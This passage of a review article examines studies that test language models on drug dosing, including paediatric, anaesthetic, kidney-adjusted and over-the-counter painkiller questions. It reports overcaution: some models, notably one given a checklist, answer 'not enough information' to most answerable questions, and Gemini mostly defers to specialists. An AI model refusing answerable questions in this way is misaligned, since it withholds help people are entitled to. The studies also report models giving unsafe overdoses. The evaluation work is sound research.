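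That omission matters because the original benchmark gave no credit for "I need the child's weight first", so a model that guessed would sometimes score where one that asked for the missing value could not. Ye and colleagues' version accepts "unknown" as an answer, and it was the right one in 7.4% of the cases they relabelled. The proportion could easily be higher in dosing advice, where a wrong guess could give a patient the wrong dose.

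The small number of dosage cases also limits what the results can show. If a new model got all 40 opioid and steroid conversions right, its true error rate on such conversions could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 conversions, researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and every reference answer would have to be correct.

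## Tests on clinical dosing cases

MedCalc-Bench has very few dosing questions, but several research groups have tested language models almost entirely on doses, using questions that a nurse, an anaesthetist or a hospital pharmacist might face. Their results seem to contradict each other. In the summer of 2024, ChatGPT made no mistakes in a test on children's medicines, but in another test, nine of the ten maximum doses it gave for local anaesthetics were unsafe. The tasks in the two tests were very different.

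### Doses from a complete order

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine questions to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 8B, a small open model. (The paper calls the Claude model 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others.) Two senior nurses wrote the questions. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, for a child who weighs 10 kg. The bottle holds 50 mL, with 1.25 g of the drug in every 5 mL. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 mL. The nurse or model has to convert grams to milligrams and ignore the size of the bottle.

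The 101 nurses averaged 93% on the nine questions. ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right. Llama 3 8B got six right (67%), and its three wrong doses were all too low. Between 15% and 17% of the nurses missed each of the two questions they found hardest, and the lowest-scoring nurse got five right. The nurses made only about 60 mistakes in total, so at least 39 of them must have got every question right, as ChatGPT-4o and Claude did.

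The comparison of completion times means little. The models took 16 to 75 seconds and the nurses averaged 27 minutes, but the nurses' times had a standard deviation of more than two hours, presumably because some left the online survey open and came back to it.

### What nine right answers prove

A perfect score on nine questions is weak evidence that a model's error rate is low. If a model gets a fraction p of such questions wrong, its chance of answering n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

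| Right answers, no mistakes | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So a model that answers all nine questions correctly could still get more than a quarter of such questions wrong. Nor does a perfect score show that the model is more accurate than the nurses, whose average error rate was about 7%. A model with the same error rate would get nine questions in a row right 53% of the time. A model would need to answer 43 questions without a mistake to put the upper limit on its error rate below the nurses' average.

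Levin and colleagues almost certainly asked the models each question many times, although their methods section doesn't mention repeats. Their regression counts 356 participants, but only 101 were nurses. The mean score (91.03) and standard deviation (13.87) of the whole group are consistent with the other 255 being 75 runs of Llama and 180 runs of ChatGPT and Claude combined. If half of those 180 runs were ChatGPT's, it gave 810 right answers, and the formula would put its error rate below 0.4%.

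That lower limit applies only to the same nine questions. The evidence for how the models would handle another drug or unit is still only nine questions. The repeats do show that the models were consistent. ChatGPT and Claude made no errors, while Llama failed the same three questions every time, so a nurse who asked it one of those questions again as a check would have received another wrong answer.

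### Maximum doses of local anaesthetics

Too much local anaesthetic can cause seizures or stop the heart. In *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), Suppan, Fubini and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 1.0 for the maximum safe dose in ten invented cases. They put each case to each assistant once, in June 2024, and did not supply the dosing rule.

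The rule they used for the reference answers has several steps:

- Take the lowest of the patient's actual weight, the ideal weight for the patient's height, and 70 kg.
- Multiply it by the drug's limit in mg/kg.
- Subtract 20% if the patient has one risk factor, such as an age of 70 or more, weak kidneys or pregnancy, and 30% for two or more.
- Where the question asks for a volume, convert the result to millilitres and round down.

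In an invented example, a 75-year-old with weak kidneys weighs 80 kg, has an ideal weight of 60 kg, and needs a drug with a limit of 3 mg/kg. Multiplying the actual weight by the limit gives 240 mg. The full rule uses the ideal weight, which gives 60 × 3 = 180 mg, and then subtracts 30%, which leaves 126 mg. Each calculation is easy, but someone who skips the adjustments gets nearly twice the safe maximum.

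ChatGPT exceeded the maximum dose in nine of the ten cases, and those nine doses averaged about three times the maximum. Copilot answered nine cases and exceeded the maximum in six. Gemini mostly told the user to consult a specialist and gave only three dose ranges, two of which were too high even at their lower end.

The worst errors came in the four cases where the doctor mixes two anaesthetics. Their toxic effects add up, so the safe dose of each is lower than when it is given alone. ChatGPT's doses in these cases averaged 4.6 times the maximum, compared with 1.7 times in its five overdoses of a single drug. In one mixture, the maximum safe dose of lidocaine was 40 mg, but ChatGPT and Copilot both answered 270 mg. A common limit for lidocaine on its own is 4.5 mg/kg, or 270 mg for a 60 kg adult, so both assistants may have ignored the second drug. They also gave identical figures in three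 other cases, which suggests a shared faulty rule rather than random arithmetic slips. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so the two could share such a rule.

A small test can show that a tool is unsafe far more easily than it can show that one is safe. By the same reasoning as for the nine right answers, nine unsafe doses out of ten put ChatGPT's true rate of unsafe doses above about 60% on cases like these, so ten cases are enough to show a serious problem.

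### Patients with weak kidneys

In *MedCalc-Bench*, calculating creatinine clearance correctly completes the task, but a hospital pharmacist then has to decide whether to adjust the dose of each drug. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) tests chatbots on that decision. Researchers in Leipzig used the discharge medicines of 100 real geriatric patients, who were on an average of 11 drugs each. They gave four chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a tool for searching research papers) each patient's kidney function and drug list, and asked whether any dose should change. They asked in English and in German and repeated every question eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers in October 2024.

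The sample is the largest of any study here, but the scores don't show how many patients would have received a wrong dose. A pharmacist scored each answer out of 21 points, with only eight for recommending the right dose and another eight for citing suitable references. In principle, a chatbot could get every dose wrong and still score 62%. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 43% in German.

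ChatGPT's answers got worse and potentially more harmful as patients' kidney function declined, though the correlation between kidney function and answer quality was weak, at about 0.2. Sixty-two of the patients had only slightly reduced kidney function, eight had severely reduced function, and none had kidney failure, so for many of them the right answer was probably to change little or nothing.

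For *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues wrote three cases about antibiotics for patients whose kidneys had suddenly failed. Two of the patients were children on continuous dialysis in intensive care. Between July and September 2025, six investigators put all three cases to the free versions of six tools, including ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An answer got full credit if it matched the group's own consensus on dose, interval and infusion time, and partial credit if only the total daily dose matched.

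OpenEvidence, which its makers trained on medical literature, matched the consensus 94% of the time. Copilot, Claude and Perplexity each matched it 69% of the time, ChatGPT 50% and Gemini 28%. OpenEvidence never used an equation for how the body handles a drug. ChatGPT used such equations in 15 of its 18 answers, and the reviewers found them appropriate every time, yet it matched the consensus only about half as often as OpenEvidence. In cases like these, finding a published dose seems to work better than calculating one.

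In the adult case, a 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg has a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL, up from 1.5 the day before, and has produced no urine for 24 hours. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives her a clearance of 27 mL/min, but it assumes a stable creatinine level, and hers is still rising because her kidneys have almost stopped working. Her true clearance is close to zero, so an assistant could do the calculation correctly and still recommend far too much. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine, a dose that Hambrick and colleagues considered potentially toxic. Too much cefepime can damage the nervous system.

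The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. When an investigator entered the same question three times in fresh sessions, ChatGPT's highest daily dose was on average nearly six times its lowest, and OpenEvidence's was one and a half times its lowest. In the most extreme set of three answers, the highest dose was 11 times the lowest.

This seems to conflict with the Leipzig study, which found its chatbots highly reproducible. But that study compared average scores over 100 patients, and averages can hide such changes, as they did in the repeat runs on MedCalc-Bench. It also had the chatbots judge whether existing doses needed adjusting, which leaves less room for variation than choosing a dose from scratch.

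### Order sentences and whole regimens

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could write medication orders, which state the drug, strength, route and frequency. In the summer of 2025 they gave it 38 drug names, one at a time, with five example orders to imitate and no patient information. Six orders (16%) contained a drug error, eight used a wrong or non-standard abbreviation, and 25 (66%) had neither fault. Because the sample was small, the true rate of drug errors could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 30%.

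GPT-4o made several kinds of drug errors. It ordered hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, twice a day when patients need it at least three or four times. It also ordered short-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, twice a day instead of four times. It ordered ordinary bupropion as a 150 mg tablet, a strength that exists only in slow-release form. It left out the strength of an eye drop, and told the patient to take a "puff" from a dry powder inhaler, which does not release puffs. For a diarrhoea drug, it gave the right dose in milligrams but specified one tablet, which contains only half that dose.

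That last mistake is consistent with another of the group's experiments, in which they asked GPT-4o to list every form and strength in which each of 290 drugs is sold in the United States. Its list was completely correct for 48% of the drugs, and on average it left out 1.2 products per drug and invented 1.1. Anyone converting milligrams into tablets or millilitres needs the strength of a product that the pharmacy stocks. In the paediatric study, the nurses gave that strength in their questions.

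In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2023 to write a complete drug list for each of seven intensive care patients. Seven specialist pharmacists reviewed every list. They found at least one life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their reviews for GPT-4 and 57% for Claude 2.

These percentages are shares of reviews, and there were only seven lists per model. GPT-4's 16% is 8 reviews out of 49, which could come from one list condemned by all seven pharmacists and another condemned by one. The pharmacists also flagged about four problems in each GPT-4 list, but most were treatments they considered unnecessary or would have improved on. The median pharmacist found one outright error across all seven lists.

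### Why the results clash

| Study | Models and date of test | Rule in the question? | Separate cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 or 3.5, Llama 3 8B; June–August 2024 | Yes | 9 | 100%, 100% and 67% right |
| Suppan and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Gemini 1.0; June 2024 | No | 10 | Unsafe in 9 of 10, 6 of 9 and 2 of 3 answers |
| *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* | GPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Scite; October 2024 | No | 100 | Median quality scores from 43% to 76% |
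| Hambrick and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four other tools; July–September 2025 | No | 3 | 28% to 94% agreement with experts |
| Henry and colleagues | GPT-4o; summer 2025 | No | 38 | Drug error in 16% of orders |
| Chase and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B; autumn 2023 | No | 7 | Life-threatening advice in 16% to 57% of reviews |

Levin's and Suppan's groups both tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, using versions of GPT-4. One group found no errors and the other found almost nothing but errors, so the models' age does not explain this contrast, the sharpest among the studies. A year later, the newer GPT-5 agreed with the experts only half the time, although on much harder cases. Model size mattered in the paediatric study, where Llama 3 8B, which was as new as the other models but far smaller, failed a third of the questions even when given the rule.

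The scores correspond much more closely to whether the question supplied the rule. Only one study supplied it, and that study had the only perfect scores. Similarly, in the open-book experiment on MedCalc-Bench, adding the formula to the prompt raised one model's score by 30 percentage points.

But the paediatric questions were also the shortest, so the table can't separate recalling a rule from combining several adjustments. The anaesthetic study helps a little, because Suppan and colleagues also judged the answers by a simpler rule that many clinicians use, which multiplies actual weight by the drug's limit. ChatGPT's overdoses then fell from nine to four, and Copilot's from six to three. ChatGPT had answered four questions about mixtures and Copilot three, so the remaining overdoses were probably those answers. Suppan and colleagues confirm this for Gemini. If so, the assistants could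 multiply a weight by a limit they remembered, but failed when they had to combine that with anything else.

*Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance* used 219 multiple-choice questions from pharmacy courses. GPT-4 correctly answered 87% of the recall questions but only 67% of those that required applying the knowledge to a case.

The number of doses judged unsafe depends on the scoring rule. Of ChatGPT's ten anaesthetic doses, nine were unsafe by the full rule, seven by ideal weight alone and four by actual weight. The full rule also counts any excess as an overdose, so Copilot's 10 mL against a maximum of 9 mL was scored the same as its 270 mg against a maximum of 40 mg. A dose that is far too low counts as safe. Copilot once suggested 33.75 mg where the maximum was 123.75 mg, which might well leave the patient in pain during the operation.

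The choice of reference matters at least as much in the kidney cases. Hambrick and colleagues also compared the answers with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Claude's agreement dropped from 69% to 28%, and Gemini's from 28% to 6%. Part of a model's apparent error rate is therefore disagreement among experts about the right dose, though that doesn't excuse a tool whose own answers differ by a factor of six.

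### Which kinds of error the models made

Most of the errors that these papers describe in enough detail to classify are rule errors, including the probable neglect of the second anaesthetic, the missing reductions for age or illness, and the wrong frequencies for hydralazine and diltiazem. As early as January 2023, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, noticed that when ChatGPT made errors on questions that needed a number, it tended to give the right drug but the wrong dose, though they did not work out why.

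Input errors are rare in these studies because the researchers typed in the weight, kidney function and drug list themselves. The closest example is the order with half the right number of tablets, where GPT-4o used a tablet strength that does not exist. The studies therefore don't measure how often a model would pick up the wrong weight from a real patient record.

The one clear unit error is in a meropenem answer in the kidney series. Claude recommended a continuous infusion of 320 to 400 mg a day for a two-year-old who weighed 10 kg, and stated that this was 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour. Hambrick and colleagues give the correct figure as 1.3 to 1.7 mg/kg per hour. Dividing 320 and 400 by 24 hours gives 13.3 and 16.7, so Claude had correctly calculated the mg per hour for the whole child but labelled it mg/kg per hour. The stated rate was ten times too high because she weighed 10 kg, and the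 same mistake would have made it 35 times too high for a 35 kg child.

The daily dose in that answer was also wrong. The experts' consensus for this child was 800 to 1,200 mg a day, so the recommended total was less than half of what she needed. A nurse who set the pump by the answer's hourly figure would have given her 3,100 to 4,100 mg a day, several times too much. The answer also contained several correct equations.

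Wording errors appeared mainly in the order sentences. GPT-4o used abbreviations that safety bodies advise against, such as "OU" for both eyes, and invented the abbreviation "QIDAC", which would mean four times a day with meals.

Plain arithmetic errors are harder to find. Hambrick and colleagues mention occasional ones without counting them. Llama's three failures may be arithmetic errors, but Levin and colleagues report only that the doses were too low, and a missed conversion from grams could cause that as easily as a division error. The Leipzig scores can't be sorted by type of error because they combine several qualities in one number. Neither can the intensive care reviews, which separate outright errors from missed improvements but don't give the cause of either.

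### Insulin and the newest models

Insulin is an obvious candidate for this kind of testing because patients adjust the dose often and a mistake can kill within hours. Yet the 2026 review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* found that rigorous tests of language models on diabetes medication questions were still scarce.

Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the weight, stage of pregnancy and glucose readings of 60 women with diabetes in pregnancy into ChatGPT and asked for a starting regimen. ChatGPT recommended 13.3 units a day more than the women's clinicians had started them on. That is a large gap for a first dose, where caution is normal. But doctors often start low and increase the dose over the following visits, so the comparison doesn't establish which dose would have controlled the women's glucose better.

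An insulin dose for a meal also depends on an estimate of the meal's carbohydrate content, which is another possible source of input error. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* compared four chatbots' estimates with those of clinicians. For a patient who takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, an estimate that is 10 g too high adds an unneeded unit. Overestimates of more than 10 g were uncommon for all four chatbots. ChatGPT's estimates led to the smallest differences in dose and Claude's to the largest.

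Few tests cover models released in 2026. In *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), which researchers have since extended to newer models, two reviewers rated answers about a proposed medicine for 12 patient profiles. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged more than 4.5 on all five of their scales when it could draw on retrieved documents. High ratings on 12 profiles are encouraging, but they don't measure how often a dose was wrong. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on parents' questions and found that even Claude Opus 5.5 often advised extra insulin without adequately warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose.

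For the strongest models, the evidence on doses for clinicians is mostly indirect. Their near-perfect scores on radiation calculations in November 2026 suggest that they would have little trouble with the arithmetic. Those scores don't show whether the models would recall the right anaesthetic limit, or notice that a formula doesn't fit a patient whose kidneys failed yesterday. Models released in 2026 also appear to have had no comparable test on infusion rates or on chemotherapy, where doses depend on body surface area and the margin for error is small.

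## Tests on everyday questions about the next dose

About a third of American adults (34%) use AI chatbots for health questions, and 22% use them for information about treatments, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that the share of adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

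In late 2025, Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that 46% of people who had recently used AI for health had asked about the side effects of medicines. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant by topic. Among conversations about a condition and its care, the largest topic was medicines, supplements and treatments, at 18.5%. One in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent, and personal questions became more common in the evening and at night, when it is harder to reach a pharmacist. Neither study counted questions about doses, and nobody else seems to have done so. If a third of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States use chatbots for health, and one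 in a hundred of those users has ever asked about a dose, that would be about 900,000 people.

### The DoseBench questions

People often ask whether it is safe to take another painkiller yet. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built DoseBench, a test of 230 such questions. They took 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing sets of medical questions and wrote eight themselves. All the questions concern adults taking over-the-counter paracetamol or ibuprofen, and the dosing rules come from the US labels.

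| Product | Dose and interval | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg paracetamol) | 2 tablets every 4–6 hours | 10 tablets (3,250 mg) |
| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg paracetamol) | 2 caplets every 6 hours | 6 caplets (3,000 mg) |
| Advil (200 mg ibuprofen) | 1 tablet every 4–6 hours, or 2 if 1 does not work | 6 tablets (1,200 mg) |

Two people labelled each question "yes", "no" or "not enough information", and they agreed on 222 of the 230. A dose got a "no" if it broke a rule under every reasonable reading of the question, and a "yes" if it passed every check under every reasonable reading. If a missing detail could change the answer, the label was "not enough information". For example, taking 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once is a "no". If someone asks about taking another 500 mg because the first 500 mg didn't work, but doesn't say when they took it, the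 label is "not enough information" because the interval is unknown. The final set has 74 questions labelled "yes", 114 "no" and 42 "not enough information".

The 24-hour limit is the easiest rule to get wrong. Suppose a woman takes 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol at 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00, wakes in pain at 02:00 and asks whether she can take another 1,000 mg. There are three checks:

- Single dose: 1,000 mg is two caplets, which the label allows.
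- Interval: six hours have passed since 20:00, which the label also allows.
- Total: she has taken 3,000 mg since 02:00 the day before, and another dose would make 4,000 mg, which is over the 3,000 mg limit.

The answer is "no", and she has to wait until 08:00. The first dose will then be exactly 24 hours old and no longer count under the benchmark's convention, so the total including the new dose will be 3,000 mg.

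A model might wrongly answer "yes" here if it checks only the interval between doses, restarts the daily count at midnight, or uses the general adult maximum for paracetamol, 4,000 mg a day, instead of this product's lower limit. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made a related mistake when a Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It compared the daily total with 4,000 mg and approved, although each dose was twice the single-dose limit.

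### Why equally accurate models differ in danger

Kousar and colleagues asked eight models every question five times and took each model's most common answer to a question as its verdict. Accuracy is the share of a model's 230 verdicts that matched the label. The false approval rate is the share of the 114 doses forbidden by the dosing rule that the model said were allowed.

| Model | False approvals | Accuracy | Consistency | Missing information recognised |
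|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 54.8% | 93.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 62.2% | 87.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 53.0% | 82.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% | 49.6% | 80.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.2% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 44.8% | 85.1% | 7.1% |

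GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, are almost equally accurate, with 125 and 126 right answers. They also rejected nearly the same number of forbidden doses, 56 and 55. Of the forbidden doses they didn't reject, GPT-4o mini approved 55, while GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 and mostly answered "not enough information" to the rest. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally, but a wrong approval may lead someone to take too much paracetamol, whereas "not enough information" means they still have to check the packet.

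GPT-4o mini made up the difference on the other questions. It tended to answer "yes", which was right often enough to make its average score look respectable. It approved 65 of the 74 permitted doses, compared with 38 for GPT-5.6-terra, but recognised missing information in only 4 of 42 cases, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6-terra.

A low rate of false approvals doesn't prove skill either. A program that always answered "no" would never approve a forbidden dose, and it would score 49.6% on this test, the same as Llama 3 8B, but it would be useless to someone in pain who could safely take a tablet. With 230 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so most of the differences in that column could be chance. The gap in false approvals between GPT-4o mini (39% to 57%) and GPT-5.6-terra (9% to 22%) is too large to be chance.

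GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, at 93.6%, yet it was wrong on almost half the questions. Consistency is the share of a model's five answers to a question that match its most common answer, so a model that replies "not enough information" all five times is fully consistent even if the question's label is "no". Most of GPT-5.6-terra's errors come from interpreting the questions the same way each time, so a user who asks again will usually get the same mistake. The free versions of chatbots that Hambrick and colleagues tested on kidney patients varied far more, but they had to produce a dose, whereas DoseBench offers only three answers. With five replies and three options, at least two replies must match, so even a model that guessed would score at least 40% for consistency.

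### What a checklist and the drug label changed

Kousar and colleagues then repeated the test with three longer prompts. The first added a one-sentence checklist covering the drug's strength, the earlier doses, the time since the last dose, the 24-hour total and any missing details. The second added the dosing rules and warnings from the labels, which is a form of open-book prompting. The third added both. The table shows the results for the two newest models.

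| Prompt | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | False approvals | Missing information recognised | GPT-5.6-terra: accuracy | False approvals | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Drug label | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

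The checklist reduced false approvals in all eight models and helped them all recognise missing information. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, below the 32.2% that a program would get by always answering "yes". A developer who tracked only false approvals would miss this drop. Of the model's 71 right answers, 40 were on questions with missing information, so it answered only 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer correctly. It presumably answered "not enough information" to most of the others.

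Caution doesn't always reduce accuracy. The checklist raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the open models, from 57.8% to 63.0%. It also cut false approvals from 24.6% to 14.9% and more than tripled the model's recognition of missing information.

The drug label raised accuracy in all eight models, but the median gain was only 3.7 percentage points, far below the 30 points that one model gained on MedCalc-Bench when Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the formula. More worryingly, the median change in false approvals was zero, and GPT-5.6-terra approved 17 forbidden doses both with and without the label. The models had the limit in the prompt and still failed to apply it to the doses and times in the question, so not knowing the limit can't be the main reason for false approvals.

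Six of the eight models also became worse at detecting that something was missing when they were given the label. Perhaps a page of definite rules makes a definite answer more likely, though the experiment did not test why. Adding the checklist to the label reversed much of this decline and gave GPT-5.6-terra its best balance, although the model still approved 14 of the 114 forbidden doses, about one in eight.

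### Why a simple program answered so few questions

The label rules are explicit enough for a short program to apply, so Kousar and colleagues wrote one. It used regular expressions (text search patterns) to find the drug, amounts and times in a question, then checked them against the rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions (16.5%) and answered 13 of those correctly.

The obstacle was extracting the parameters from the questions. The program failed to read 189 questions, and in 162 of them it could not work out the timing. People rarely write "last dose at 20:00", and a pattern that finds "6 hours ago" will miss "just before bed". The program also stopped processing some questions because they mentioned another medicine.

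The program's poor score on the 38 questions it did read has more to do with its design. It checked the interval and the 24-hour total but not the size of a single dose. For the new dose, it normally used the amount the label recommends instead of the amount the person proposed to take. The result is evidence against this program and against using search patterns to read informal questions, but it shows little about how well a program would do if it received the right values.

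### How far the DoseBench scores apply

Some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. The people who labelled the questions assumed an otherwise healthy adult, but the basic prompt left out that assumption and instructed the models to choose "not enough information" if they could not decide without unsupported assumptions. For example, one woman asked whether 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol is safe in one dose before hair removal every few weeks. The labelled answer is "yes", but "not enough information" would not be bad advice, because the answer could depend on her liver health and whether she takes other medicines that contain paracetamol. The missing assumption probably lowered the scores of the more cautious models, including GPT-5.6-terra.

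A forbidden dose is also not always harmful. The label on British packs of 500 mg paracetamol allows eight tablets, or 4,000 mg, in 24 hours, so the woman who wakes at 02:00 could take her fourth dose under that label. The benchmark scores approving that dose the same as approving a much larger overdose.

The choice of models matters even more. Five of the eight are small or mid-sized open models from 2024, and the others are not among the strongest of late 2026. Kousar and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra with reasoning switched off, so the models could write only a sentence or two of explanation before the verdict. GPT-5 became far more accurate at arithmetic when it could write out its reasoning, and doing so could well help models add up doses over 24 hours too. The scores are a reason to be wary of quick answers from cheap models, but they probably overstate the error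 rate of a leading assistant that takes time to reason.

The test covers only two drugs and includes no children or prescription medicines. Only 13 of its questions are mainly about the 24-hour total. Models also had to answer by picking one of three letters, whereas a pharmacist would respond to many of these questions by asking when the person took the last dose.

### Missing information as a cause of wrong doses

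Questions that left out dosing details had the lowest average accuracy of any category in DoseBench, at 43.4%, with individual models ranging from 19.4% to 77.8%. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes how such errors arise. The user's request is clear and gives no sign of a problem, so the model silently assumes a value for the missing detail instead of asking, and its answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

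The size of the dosing error depends on which detail is missing. In *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, a study at a Saudi hospital, children aged two to four weighed 14.6 kg on average. If an assistant assumes that weight, 15 mg/kg of paracetamol comes to 219 mg. A child one standard deviation (2.8 kg) below the average weighs 11.8 kg and should have 177 mg, so the assumption gives about a quarter too much. A wrong guess about the medicine's strength causes a larger error. British pharmacies sell children's paracetamol at 120 mg and at 250 mg in 5 mL, so a parent who measures the volume for the weaker liquid from a bottle of the stronger one gives more than twice the dose. Overlooking a dose that the other parent gave an hour ago also doubles the amount the child receives.

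In April 2024, for *Accuracy, appropriateness, and readability of ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5*, Gupta, Kahlun and colleagues asked both models 23 questions that parents often have after a visit to the emergency department, including how much Tylenol to give a feverish six-month-old. They deliberately left out the child's weight. Two paediatric emergency doctors rated the answers. They gave ChatGPT-4's first answers only four ratings below "accurate", but three of these were for questions about a dose, and both doctors faulted the answer about Tylenol. Gupta and colleagues blame the missing weight, which is plausible, but they did not ask the same questions with a weight included. When Levin's group supplied the weight in their questions for nurses, ChatGPT-4o made no mistakes.

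The researchers also asked the models to simplify each answer. For a question about ibuprofen for a four-month-old, both doctors accepted ChatGPT-4's first answers but rejected the simplified ones. This suggests that a parent who asks for plainer language can get worse advice, which tests of only the first answer don't measure.

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, covered a wider range of advice, and 73 of their 222 questions were about babies and children. They typed in short questions as patients would, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. The share of answers that doctors judged unsafe ranged from 5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 13% (GPT-4o and Llama 3). One fault the doctors could mark was failing to ask an essential question about the patient. The models date from 2024, and a single doctor judged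 each answer.

### What happens when the chatbot can ask back

An assistant can avoid guessing by asking for the missing detail, but models don't do this reliably. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026), which describes a prototype, found that models tend to take what a customer types at face value and that it is often hard to make them ask follow-up questions. The developers had some success with a tool that told the model which question to ask next. Newer models still miss questions. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 models talk to simulated patients and measured how much of a medical checklist of questions each one covered. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 61%, GPT-6 Astra 59% and GPT-5.6 Terra 50%. The checklists were for health consultations in general, so these scores don't show how often a model would ask about the last dose.

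Asking for a missing fact can help a great deal when that fact decides the answer. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, placed a program between the user and the chatbot to identify missing details and ask for them. One of their tests resembles DoseBench in that the chatbot must judge whether a food is safe for a person with an unstated health condition. Of 186 unsafe foods, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 42 without the extra questions and 6 with them. GPT-5.5's approvals fell from 22 to 14, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 5 to 26. Without the details, Gemini had been cautious and had also rejected more of the safe foods. The researchers built the test so that the hidden condition mattered and the program could always find it out, whereas a tired parent may not be able to supply the missing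 fact.

Real users may not know the answer, or may not see why the question matters. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that people struggle to give a chatbot the context it needs and that models do much worse when the facts arrive over several messages than all at once. No published trial seems to have had real users talk to a chatbot about a dose. The nearest is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios set at home and decided whether to stay there, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some of the participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A similar trial on children's medicines would have to record how much the parent draws into the syringe as well as what the chatbot recommends, because families also make measuring errors.

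## Evidence from real patient records and products in use

Most of the clinical tests described so far gave the model a short, tidy summary of the patient. Real records are longer and can list a tablet the patient stopped months ago next to the one that replaced it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The data cover 2,125,549 adults, with a mean of about 1,000 entries per patient.

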